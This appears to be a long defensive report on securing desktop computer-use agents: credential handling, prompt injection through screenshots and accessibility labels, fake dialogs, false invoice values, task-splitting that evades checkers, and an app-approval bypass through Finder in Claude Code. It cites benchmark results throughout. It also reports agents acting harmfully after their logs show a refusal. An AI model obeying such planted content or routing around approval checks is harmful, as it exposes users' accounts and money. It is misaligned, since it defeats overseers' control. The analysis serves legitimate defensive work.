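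Each application has to turn the protection on. Apple's standard password fields do, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has its own code to do this. Firefox's password fields once did not, according to an old report in Mozilla's bug tracker. Around 2014, Bitsplitting found that Apple's Terminal left the feature off by default, even while the user was typing an administrator password, and that Apple's Screen Sharing program didn't offer it at all. In a forum post, a 1Password user called volts reported that Safari used it for masked fields but not after the user revealed the password.

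Secure input can also stay on by mistake, which stops text-expansion and shortcut tools from working. *Secure Input blocking other apps event taps* (2026), a complaint from July, describes this happening with 1Password. Developers have also reported that macOS may keep another program from coming to the front while secure input is active. This would block some focus-stealing windows just when the agent is typing a password, but a harness shouldn't rely on it, since developers noticed it mainly as an obstacle.

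Secure Event Input offers little protection from the agent itself. It restricts reading keystrokes but not generating them, and the harness already has the text it is typing. It doesn't block screenshots or clear the clipboard. If focus has moved to a chat window, the chat program is the frontmost application and receives the password like any other text. A fraudulent website's login page can have a working masked field, with Secure Event Input on, and still send the password to a thief.

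### Keeping secrets from the model

The safest design keeps the password out of the model's context. There are several ways to do this, which differ most in who makes sure the password goes to the right place.

| Method | Who checks the destination | What can still leak during sign-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user takes over and types | The user | The typing, if the harness keeps recording; the password, if the page is fake |
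| A password manager or credential store fills the field | The manager, if it compares the website's address with the saved one | The filled password, to scripts on the page or if someone reveals it |
| The harness excludes password windows from capture | Nobody, so it needs one of the other methods | Secrets outside password fields |
| A passkey replaces the password | The browser and the device or program that holds the key | No reusable password, unless the site falls back to one |

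The model is a poor choice for checking where passwords go. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented account details and sent the models to real-looking and deceptive login pages for 15 fictional services. Every model submitted details to deceptive pages, even when its only instruction was to sort an inbox. When the user asked for a sign-in, giving the models the official domain and telling them to verify it reduced leaks for most of them, and they also completed more genuine logins.

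The models did badly when a phishing email concerned a real task. The safe course was to ignore the link and sign in at the real address, which the researchers had put in the agent's records or inbox. Depending on the model, agents did so in 0% to 27.7% of runs. The agents in this study read page text and web addresses directly, but a desktop agent may have to read the address from a small part of a screenshot, where a misspelt domain is harder to spot.

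The benchmark counts a destination as safe if it has the service's official host name and a valid encrypted connection. Ordinary software can apply that rule exactly. A model may overlook one changed letter in a domain, but a password manager won't fill in a password there because it has none saved for that exact domain.

### User takeover

When the agent reaches the supplier's login page, it can stop and let the user type the password. This works with any website or desktop program and requires no new software. OpenAI tells Codex users that they can take over at any time.

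The harness has to stop its own input before the user begins typing the password. Otherwise a click left over from an earlier request could move focus when the user is halfway through. The harness should also stop taking screenshots and recording keystrokes until the user hands control back. OpenAI's manual doesn't state whether Codex does this.

The user has to check the address, and people are not especially good at that either. They may be less careful than usual because the agent brought them to the page and they assume it is the right one. Opening the site from a bookmark before typing anything avoids the problem. Takeover is also impractical for work that runs overnight or on a locked Mac. A user who has to sign in five times a day will be tempted to put the password in the chat.

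### Password managers and credential stores

A password manager can fill in the supplier's password without showing it to the model. The agent requests a login, the manager compares the address in the browser with the saved one, the user approves with a fingerprint, and the manager fills in the field. If the manager also has buttons that copy the password or fill it in on an unrecognised site, the agent must not be able to press them.

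Address matching works only for websites. A desktop program has no address, so the password manager would have to identify it some other way, such as by its digital signature. Many managers leave the user to copy and paste the password, which brings back the clipboard problem. This is a difficulty for desktop agents because they are mainly used to operate old software with no web version.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a credential store that can sign agents in to websites and desktop programs with nobody present. Microsoft says the store encrypts the credentials and never exposes them to the AI model, but it doesn't explain in its announcement what verifies that the login page is genuine. If the model chooses the field and the store fills it without checking the page, an attacker who misleads the model can still receive a password the model has never seen.

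Even when the address is correct and the site is genuine, the agent may have no reason to sign in there. LoginTrap studies web pages that make a login seem necessary for a task that doesn't need one. A line on the supplier's page might ask the agent to sign in to the user's mail "to verify the invoice". If the agent went to the real mail site, the address would match and the password manager would offer the password. The approval prompt should therefore name both the site and the task, so that the user can notice if the task doesn't require that login.

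### Leaving password windows out of screenshots

Kiro never reads password fields and never captures a window that contains one. The harness enforces this rule, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The rule also protects passwords that the user or a password manager enters while the agent is running.

If the whole login window is excluded from the agent's view, the agent can't see error messages or a warning that the site is suspicious. The user or the password manager has to handle that step. Excluding only the password field would let the agent see more, but the protection would then depend on the harness finding the field's exact position on every screen.

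The rule works only if the harness detects the password field. When someone reveals a password, many websites turn the masked field into an ordinary text box, and a harness that looks for masked fields may then capture the whole password. A safer harness would record that the window had contained a password and exclude that window until the login was over. Recovery codes, card numbers and passwords in a notes file need other protection, such as closing any window that shows them.

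### Passkeys

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a user creates for one website. The site keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. To sign in, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser passes it on with the site's domain. After the user approves, usually with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device or password manager signs the challenge with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key.

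There is no password for the agent to type into the wrong window or leave in a log. A lookalike site gets no usable signature, because the browser reports that site's own domain and no key exists for it. The check doesn't depend on how the page looks to the model or the user. Of the four methods, this is the strongest check on the destination.

Many sites that accept a passkey also accept a password, so a fake page can claim that the passkey has failed and ask for the password. If the approval step accepts a PIN and the agent knows it, the agent may be able to approve its own sign-in. A fingerprint given for the agent's sign-in, like one given for an installer, does not prove what the approval is for. A passkey that requires a fingerprint is still the best choice where the supplier offers it. Otherwise, a password manager with strict address matching is better than takeover for most people.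 Excluding password windows from capture is a useful addition to either.

### After the sign-in

Once the agent is signed in, the sign-in method no longer makes much difference. The website gives the browser a session token, usually a cookie, and accepts requests that carry it without requiring the password or passkey again. The agent can use the account until the session ends, and so can malware that steals the token. Keystrokes that go to the wrong field of the supplier's site now change the user's real account, and the site cannot detect the mistake.

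A website can ask for a fresh fingerprint before a payment or a change of bank details. The user can sign the agent out when the task ends, but this doesn't undo what it has already done. If the supplier offers several logins for one customer, the user can give the agent one that allows it to download invoices but not change payment details. For this task, that would protect the user more than hiding the password to the full account.

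## Malicious instructions on the screen

A supplier login that can only download invoices limits what the agent can do on the supplier's website, but the agent still reads whatever the supplier sends. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other invoices, the agent may read it while the mail program is open in the same session, and whether the agent obeys depends mostly on the model.

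### Why the model may obey

Because the model receives the user's request and the screen together, developers have to train it to treat only the request as instructions. But it can't ignore all instructions on the screen, because ordinary work often requires following them. For example, a form may specify a date format, and an installer may require a click on "Next". The model has to judge each time whether following the text serves the user's request.

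Screenshots make it harder to tell which text came from outsiders. When a harness fetches an email through an API, the sender, subject and body arrive in separate fields, so it can label the body as an outsider's words. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a screen has no such boundary between a program's own interface and content that outsiders wrote.

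An agent that also reads the accessibility tree can be more vulnerable, because a website can attach labels for screen readers that never appear on the screen. Seip and colleagues cite researchers who planted triggers for agents in such labels. A user watching the agent would see nothing unusual on the page.

### Why the resulting input looks legitimate

If the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice, the operating system and the mail program accept its input as the user's, as in any confused-deputy attack. They receive the same click on "Send" whether the user or the invoice's author wanted the email sent.

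An attacker may be able to misdirect an agent with false data instead of instructions. If an invoice shows the attacker's bank account number in place of the supplier's, an agent paying the bill will copy that number into the payment form, as the user asked. A filter that looks for commands will not detect the attack because the invoice contains none. Seip and colleagues built tests of this kind, in which the false value has the same form as the true one.

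The user may not notice afterwards either, because a hijacked agent can still finish the original task. If cell B7 contains 4,180 and the agent reports success, the user has little reason to check the sent mail folder.

### Text, fake dialogs and altered images

The simplest attack is visible text, which doesn't have to read like an order to a machine. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks agents in simulated copies of common services. In one attack, it posts a link in a work chat, then sends a private message, apparently from a colleague, confirming that the link is fine. In another, it forges an email thread in which the user seems to have already approved sending out customer data. In both cases the agent treats text written by the attacker as evidence of permission.

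Fake dialogs and pop-ups exploit the agent's need to clear obstacles before it can continue. A dialog drawn by a web page appears in the agent's screenshot and accepts its clicks, unlike a Windows administrator prompt on the secure desktop. In their tests of harmless requests on an Ubuntu desktop, described earlier, Ding and colleagues included 50 tasks with pop-ups tailored to what the agent was doing. They counted an attack as successful if, in any of three runs, the agent clicked the option that meant trusting the pop-up.

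In a test with fake dialog boxes, Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the box in 94% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. Six open-source models clicked it in 92% to 100%. Opus sometimes noticed that a box was not a genuine Chrome dialog and dismissed it, while Sonnet treated such boxes as real. The test measures only the click, not the damage that could follow, but many real attacks need just one click to begin.

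Images can carry instructions as written words, which a model reads much as it reads other text on the screen. In one DTap example on Windows, words embedded in what looked like a planning document led the agent to send saved Wi-Fi passwords to an outside server. A filter that scans only the text of a page or file would miss words inside an image.

An attacker can also change an image's pixels so that the model misperceives it, without adding any readable words. Attackers usually calculate which small changes push the model towards a chosen output, which is easiest with a copy of the model. Seip and colleagues cite two studies that attacked desktop agents' perception this way. The attacker normally controls only part of the screen, such as an advertisement, and the harness may shrink the screenshot and blur fine changes. Attacking a closed commercial model this way is probably harder than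 writing a persuasive email.

Researchers have studied images less closely, though. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 274 papers it reviewed concentrate on text and code. A shortage of reported image attacks is therefore weak evidence that agents resist them.

### Attempted and completed harm

An agent may try to follow a malicious instruction and fail because it clicks in the wrong place or runs out of time. Ding and colleagues therefore report two rates, a distinction they take from RedTeamCUA (2025), a benchmark that plants hostile content in environments combining websites with a desktop. For N tasks, each run three times, they are

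attempt rate = (tasks in which the agent went ahead without refusing at least once) / N

attack success rate = (tasks in which the agent caused a listed harm at least once) / N.

All six open-source models had an attempt rate of 100%. One of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, caused harm in only 61.5% of the 13 tasks in which running a project's code was dangerous, but it failed at the others rather than refusing them. Larger models tended to have higher success rates, presumably because they made fewer mistakes.

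The success rate better indicates the harm an agent can do today. The attempt rate gives some indication of what a more skilful model with equally poor judgement would do, but it is a crude measure because an agent that gets sidetracked and never comes near the harmful step still counts as having attempted it.

DTap counts an attack as successful only if the attacker achieves the whole goal, so an agent that opened a password file but failed to send it would count as having resisted. DTap also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's developer kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused, probably because they requested several actions at once. An agent may therefore have done harm even if its log shows a refusal.

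### Results on full desktops

DTap covers 14 domains, including Windows and macOS. Its tests work in four stages:

1. An automated attacker receives a harmful goal and has up to ten rounds to make one agent, built on GPT-5.1, carry it out.
2. The researchers keep a selection of the attacks that worked.
3. They replay those attacks against eight combinations of model and agent software.
4. A program checks the final state of the simulated system to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

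In the indirect tests, the user asks for something legitimate and an outsider plants the attack. Success rates on Windows ranged from 2.1% for GPT-5.5 in the agent software OpenClaw to 14.7% for GPT-OSS-120B in OpenAI's kit. On macOS they ranged from zero to 38.8%. Windows was one of the safer settings, since Chen and colleagues measured rates between 17.7% and 55.7% across all domains. In the direct tests, where the user is the attacker, the Windows rates rose to between 14.2% and 47.9%.

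The agents in these tests worked through named tools, so the Windows figures don't measure attacks on an agent that clicks and types. The choice of attacks also biases the figures in both directions. Every attack had already worked on one agent, which makes the set harder to resist than a random sample, but nobody adapted the attacks to the other agents, as a determined attacker would.

Almost all of the agents refused the same harmful goals when given them openly. The attacks worked because they disguised the goal. Their success also depended on the agent software. On Windows, 13.0% of the indirect attacks against GPT-5.2 succeeded in OpenAI's kit and 9.6% in OpenClaw.

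OS-Blind, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, is closer to real desktop use because its agents worked from screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of all 300 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. In the 159 tasks where the danger came from the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing site or a pop-up, the rates were 82.4% and 54.7%. Most of these tasks contain no injected instruction, but they test whether the agent notices danger, which it also needs to do when it reads a forged email.

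When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started work, they rarely reconsidered, even if later screens contained clear warnings. This is a serious weakness for desktop agents, because an invoice containing malicious instructions usually appears several steps into a task that looked harmless at the start.

The researchers also ran the same two models on two older benchmarks. OS-Harm (2025) has 150 tasks covering misuse by the user, prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour. VPI-Bench tests how agents respond to instructions displayed on the screen, and the researchers used its 216 computer-use tasks.

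| Test | Source of the danger | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS-Harm | Misuse, injection or the agent's own errors | 150 | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| VPI-Bench | Instructions displayed on the screen | 216 | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| OS-Blind | Harmless request in a dangerous situation | 300 | 73.0% | 48.0% |

The same model looks about seven times more dangerous on VPI-Bench than on OS-Harm. OS-Harm's rate is also an average over three kinds of risk, so it doesn't measure prompt injection alone. A claim that an agent resists 91% of attacks means little if readers don't know which test was used.

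These results describe models from 2025, not current ones. Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least in their developers' tests.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

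In a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, which was released in July, and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models. Among those, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison, had a rate of 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.0% for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

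In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The true rate could be higher, because the scenarios weren't chosen at random and couldn't include attacks that nobody had invented yet.

Attack success rates against agents that control a graphical interface fell sharply in early 2026. Against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

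Two months later, the single-attempt rate for Claude Mythos Preview was 0.43%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card. The summary gives inconsistent numbers for a different benchmark, so it deserves some caution, but its figure for Opus 4.6 matches VentureBeat's. All these results are now dated, but they still show how much repeated attempts can matter.

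If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, since 1 − 0.822²⁰⁰ is nearly 1. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried and was weak against others. Readers cannot calculate either rate from the other, so developers need to publish both.

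Few developers had published detailed prompt-injection results by June 2026. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and tested repeated attempts for some of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connectors to other services, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. Desktop agents mostly face the second kind.

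Despite its openness, Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own products. It chooses the attacks, runs the test and sells the model, so it has reasons to judge the results generously, even when an outside firm supplies part of the benchmark.

### Training the model

In adversarial training, the developer collects or generates attacks and trains the model to continue the user's task despite them. One method trains the model on pairs of responses to the same attack, one safe and one unsafe, so that it learns to prefer the safe one. Another trains it to prioritise the user's instructions over text from third parties. Neither method slows down each click or relies on a separate program to recognise the attack.

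Training probably explains much of the progress since February, although the published rates are for whole models that differ in many other ways. Training is limited because a model learns from the attacks its developer thought of, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. Seip and colleagues call both training and classifiers heuristics, which lower the success rate of attacks but can't rule them out.

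A model that resists injection better isn't necessarily more careful in general. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models that Anthropic evaluated without its production safeguards.

Developers can also add a safety instruction to the model's prompt, which takes less effort but is less reliable. Ding and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs. The instruction cut the harm rate from 100% to 50% for Opus and from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. It made no difference for one open-source model.

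### Scanning the screen

A classifier is a separate model that examines what the agent is about to read and stops or warns the agent if the content looks like an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic measured the effect of its safeguards on browser agents, using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

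The improved safeguards removed more than four-fifths of the successful attacks. In a test on a graphical interface a few months later, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. A good result in a browser may therefore not carry over to a whole desktop, although the two tests counted success differently and so don't show that the safeguards got worse.

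False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose a task requires 200 screenshots and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, independently. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1%, the chance is still about 18%. Users who see the agent stop in most tasks will look for a way to turn the classifier off, so developers should publish the false alarm rate alongside the share of attacks the classifier catches.

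### Checking each action against the task

A third kind of defence checks the agent's actions before it takes them. Task Shield, which Seip and colleagues describe, blocks an action unless it contributes to what the user asked for. Copying an invoice total into a spreadsheet doesn't require sending mail, so this check should stop the agent from following the hidden line even if a classifier misses it. It helps less when the user's request is broad, because an agent told to "deal with the invoices in my inbox" has good reason to open links and send messages.

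MirrorGuard, another system of this type, compares the current screen with the agent's reasoning at every step. When it detects harmful intent, it rewrites the reasoning so that the agent refuses. On Ding and colleagues' 50 difficult tasks, it reduced harm from 100% to 24% for one open-source model and from 96% to 70% for another.

In the stronger of these results, the first model with MirrorGuard also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks (47%), which would make it useless in most offices. The tasks were fixed in advance, so the figures don't show how well MirrorGuard would work against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. The researchers couldn't apply MirrorGuard to Claude because it needs access to the model's raw reasoning.

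A checker can also miss harm when it sees only part of the task. Some agents use one model to plan and another to click. When Ding and colleagues put Claude 4.5 Sonnet in such a system, the rate of harm rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. The clicking model received small steps such as "type the username" and could no longer tell what they were for.

On 43 tasks that Sonnet had earlier refused on its own, it caused harm in 27.9% when given the original request and in 79.1% when given the same task as a list of small steps. In a separate test of 80 tasks, the planning model rejected 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once, but only 5 when it handed out two actions at a time. A checker that judges one click at a time is likely to miss harm in the same way, so it should also see the user's full request and the plan.

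None of these checks deals well with false values. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, typing the account number printed on it contributes to the task, even if the number is false. To detect that, the agent would have to compare the number with one from a source the attacker can't change, such as the supplier's record in the accounting system.

Combining the defences makes sense because they fail in different ways. Shahriar and colleagues found that no single strategy does well on all of robustness, coverage, cost and scale, and that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computation. On a desktop, a slower check also lengthens the time between the agent's screenshot and its click.

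### Is a low rate low enough?

Optimists can point to a steep fall in the measured success rates of these attacks. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". If attacks succeed only a few times in a hundred and a user is watching, using the agent may be no riskier than many other things people do on a computer.

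A rough calculation supports this view for ordinary browsing. A study cited by Seip and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or one for every 78,000 addresses. If n is the number of pages an agent reads, q the share that contain an attack and p the chance that the agent obeys, the expected number of successful attacks is

n × q × p.

An agent that reads 200 random pages a day, or 73,000 a year, encounters about 0.93 injections a year. If p, the chance that an injection succeeds, is 2%, the expected number of successes is about 0.02 a year, or one in roughly 50 years. Many of these injections may not be aimed at desktop agents, which would lower the risk further.

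This calculation doesn't hold when an attacker chooses a target. An attacker who knows that an accountant uses an agent can send it 50 different invoices, so q no longer reflects the average web page, and p should be the probability of success over repeated attempts. Across a million users, the same small risk would also produce nearly 19,000 successful attacks a year, and an attacker who emails all of them doesn't need any particular attack to succeed.

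Pessimists argue that any rate of successful attacks above zero calls for limits that the model can't override. Schneier holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI has also said it wants people to trust its browser agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. That goal is reasonable, but companies don't let even trusted colleagues make every payment alone.

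The optimists' case also depends heavily on user supervision, which is less reliable than it sounds. The user has to notice an unexpected click among hundreds and stop it before it sends a message. Users can't see attacks that rely on hidden labels or altered pixels. People also watch less closely as an agent gets better, and if attacks become rare, a user who encounters one may not have seen a failure for months.

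The pessimists' case is stronger wherever an agent can do serious harm that can't be undone. Falling attack success rates make supervised use sensible for work whose mistakes the user can find and correct, such as filling in a spreadsheet from a known supplier's invoices, but they don't justify giving an agent unsupervised access to an inbox and a bank account.

Limits outside the model also have drawbacks. Some designs keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions, and one of them stopped every attack in a version of the RedTeamCUA tasks while completing 86.2% of the legitimate work. An agent that couldn't read any text from strangers would be useless for handling invoices. But many limits, such as signing the browser out of email and the bank before the agent opens the invoice, have only minor drawbacks.

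## Approving apps and actions

Users can limit an agent themselves, for example by signing out of the bank before it opens an invoice. Claude Code and Codex also have built-in limits. Both require app approval, which is the user's permission for the agent to operate a specific application, and both restrict what the agent may do in some applications even after approval.

### What app approval adds

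On a Mac, the system's permission to click and type covers every application, so only app approval keeps an agent with that permission out of the mail program. Windows has no such permission, and Anthropic tells Windows users that setup is complete once they turn the feature on.

Before passing on a click or keystroke, the agent's harness identifies the application that would receive it and blocks the input if the user hasn't approved that application. The model can't change the list of approved applications, so if a hidden instruction in an invoice leads it to request a click in an unapproved mail program, the harness blocks the click.

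*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) classifies permission rules like this one as enforced controls and instructions to an agent as advice. Claude is also trained to avoid stock trades and sensitive data, but this training is not an enforced control, and Anthropic warns users not to rely on it instead of blocking access to sensitive apps.

App approval covers only screen control. In both products, file edits and shell commands follow separate settings, so an agent that is not allowed to open the spreadsheet program may still be able to read the spreadsheet's file with a shell command.

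### How Claude Code and Codex differ

The table compares the rules in Anthropic's documentation with those that OpenAI listed for Codex as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long approval lasts | One conversation, or 30 minutes if Dispatch started it | Until the user withdraws it, if they chose "Always allow" |
| Browsers | View only | Usable once approved |
| Terminals | Clicks only, after a warning | Blocked |
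| Code editors | Clicks only, after a warning | No special rule |
| File manager | Full control, after a warning | No special rule |
| The agent's own window | Left out of screenshots in the command-line version | Blocked |
| Other applications | Hidden while Claude controls the screen | Codex can see only approved ones |
| Stopping the agent | Escape key, from any application (command-line version) | The user can stop the task or take over |

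App approvals in Claude last for one session, which is Anthropic's term for a single conversation. In Dispatch, the feature that passes on tasks from a phone, they last only 30 minutes. Codex has an "Always allow" option, which is more convenient but riskier. If a user permanently approves the mail program so that Codex can send one reply, malicious instructions in an invoice a month later can make the agent send mail without asking the user again.

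In Claude Code, the view-only rule lets Claude read a page in the user's browser but not click "Pay" there. Claude could still act on what the page's author wrote by using another approved application. The rule steers Claude towards dedicated browser tools, which have their own checks, so Claude can still use the web.

The click-only rule stops Claude from typing a command into a terminal. It is weaker in a code editor, where Claude can often click a button that runs the open project. Codex's ban on terminals is safer and causes users little inconvenience, since both agents can run commands through a separate channel with its own approvals.

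Anthropic fixes these tiers by app category, and Claude gets full control of any app outside the listed categories, presumably including obscure terminal or trading programs that Anthropic hasn't classified. Trading platforms are view-only according to the Claude Code guide but blocked by default according to the Cowork guide. Users who want to keep Claude out of a brokerage program can add it to the desktop app's list of denied apps, but the command-line version doesn't have such a list yet.

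Hiding other applications prevents a misplaced click from landing in an unapproved chat window and keeps the user's other documents out of the screenshots. The command-line version leaves its terminal window visible to the user but removes it from screenshots, so the model never reads its output or approval prompts off the screen. Codex can't operate its own window at all, so it can't click "Allow" on its own requests.

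Claude Code reserves the Escape key while Claude is working. Pressing it stops the agent whichever window has focus, and no application receives the key press. Anthropic says this also prevents injected instructions from making the agent dismiss a dialog with Escape. Windows reserves Ctrl+Alt+Del in a similar way, but Escape depends on the agent's software rather than the operating system, so it stops working if that software fails.

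Only one Claude Code conversation can control the screen at a time. Without this rule, two agents on one desktop could take focus from each other and type into each other's windows.

### Why an application is a leaky unit

Desktop programs constantly pass work to one another, and app approval doesn't stop them. In an example from Anthropic, Claude clicks a link in an approved email program and the link opens in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening it may be enough to cause harm, because some links confirm a request as soon as they open, and a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Claude can also affect a program on the denied list through an approved one.

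Approving a file manager gives an agent even broader access. The agent can move or delete most of the user's files and open any of them in whatever program handles that type. A code editor can run programs, which is why Claude Code warns that approving one is equivalent to giving shell access.

Approving an agent to use a browser also gives it access to every account signed in there. For example, a user who lets Codex use Chrome to download invoices from a supplier's website has also approved it for webmail and the bank if Chrome is signed in to them. The approval would be much narrower if Codex used a second browser signed in only to the supplier's website.

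Approving a whole application can grant too much, even if that application never opens another one. If the user approves the mail program so that the agent can find an invoice, the agent can also send mail, and an instruction hidden in the invoice could make it do so without further approval.

Approvals are narrower in the browser built into Claude's desktop app. The user approves each website and subdomain separately, and can allow a single action without saving the approval. Even on an approved site, Anthropic says, Claude won't buy anything, create an account or get past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots) without the user's input. Approval by site works because a browser can always identify the site it is showing. A harness has no equally reliable way to identify the part of an accounting program that makes payments.

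### The Finder flaw

For part of 2026, Claude Code failed to enforce app approval for Finder, the Mac's file manager. Jha describes the flaw in *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, written for CodeAnt AI, the security company that found it and reported it to Anthropic on 24 July.

In version 2.1.218, two checks accepted Finder without consulting the list of approved apps. One identified the application under a click, and the other identified the application in front before the agent typed or used the mouse. The exemption covered everything Finder can do. Because Finder also draws the Mac's desktop, exempting harmless clicks on the background may have seemed reasonable.

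CodeAnt approved only a harmless application built for the test. Claude Code correctly blocked input to a second test application that CodeAnt had not approved, so the approval list was working. But it allowed all 11 actions in a sequence that went through Finder and ended with Terminal running a harmless command file in the user's account. The user had approved neither Finder nor Terminal and saw no further approval request.

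Claude Code classified Finder as sensitive when asking for approval, and warned users that Finder can read or write any file. The code that checked each action did not use this classification.

An attacker couldn't exploit the flaw directly. The user had to turn on screen control and approve an application other than Finder, and then something such as a prompt injection had to steer Claude towards Finder. Those conditions aren't rare for an agent that works on files from strangers.

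Anthropic rated the flaw High (7.7 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale) and released a fix in version 2.1.243 on 25 August. When CodeAnt repeated its test, Claude Code refused the first action and cancelled the other ten. On 28 August, Anthropic was preparing a security advisory, according to Jha. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it yet, so the technical details come only from CodeAnt, which sells security testing.

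Jha doesn't give the first affected version. The command-line version gained screen control around the start of April, according to Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), so the exemption could have existed for months. Soldani notes that Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322 by 12 November. Anyone who lets it update automatically should have the fix.

### Checking who receives each action

The flaw shows what a harness has to check. Let G be the set of approved applications and r(a) the application that will actually receive action a. The harness should allow the action only if

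r(a) ∈ G, and the tier of r(a) permits a.

A click goes to the application under the pointer, and a keystroke goes to the application with focus. Because a click can move focus, the harness has to identify the receiving application again before the next keystroke, and again whenever a dialog opens or a program starts. If the model requests five actions at once, the harness must check each one and cancel the rest if one fails. Jha gives essentially the same rule. A focus change between the check and the keystroke can still send the keystroke to an application the harness didn't check.

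The rule has a larger gap when the user has approved Finder. In CodeAnt's test, Claude never sent a click or keystroke to Terminal. Terminal ran because Finder opened a file that macOS passes to Terminal. Version 2.1.243 makes Claude request approval for Finder, but a user who grants it probably also lets Claude start other programs by opening files. Anthropic's warning about Finder would be more accurate if it mentioned this.

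### Approving individual actions

An agent can also ask for permission before it does something important inside an approved application. OpenAI says Codex may ask before "sensitive or disruptive actions" but doesn't list them.

How well an approval request protects the user depends on what it shows. When Claude Code wants to edit a file in its manual mode, the user sees which lines would change. A click has no such preview. The user can't tell from "Left click at (700, 400)" what the click will do, and a description such as "confirm the order" may come from a model that a hidden instruction has already misled. A safer request would take the application's name, the button's label and any web address from the harness, and show the part of the screen around the pointer.

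Users can also approve more than they realise. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) describes a prompt that asked users whether they trusted the files in a folder. The prompt didn't make clear that answering yes would let Claude Code run those files without asking again. The fix was a clearer warning.

Requests are also harder to judge from a phone, where the user sees less of the task. But *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) describes supervising from a phone or another computer as the intended way to work on Windows.

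Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, in which users approve without checking. Seip and colleagues call this a well-known problem in security, citing a 2009 article, but they don't measure it. There is little evidence about desktop agents in particular. The attack tests described earlier mostly measure what the agent does when nobody answers its requests, so they don't show how many bad requests a user would catch.

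Fewer requests might protect the user better. Suppose a person reads ten requests a day properly and approves the rest by reflex. If the agent sends 40, one of them malicious, the chance that the person reads the malicious one is 10 / 40, or 25%. If the harness sends only ten, including the malicious one, the person reads it. The numbers are invented, and a person can read a malicious request without recognising it, but asking about everything clearly uses up the person's attention.

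Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of approval requests by having background checks compare each action with the user's task. In the built-in browser, classifiers review Claude's clicks and typing on outside websites in every mode. If they flag an action, the user is asked to approve it, even in the mode that otherwise skips approval requests. Anthropic recommends that mode only inside containers or virtual machines. Users will probably pay more attention to requests that appear mainly when something looks wrong, but nobody reviews a harmful action that a classifier misses.

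Approval requests are most useful just before the agent makes a payment, deletes a file or messages a new recipient. The request should show the amount, file or address so that the user can compare it with what they intended.

### Planning before the agent reads the screen

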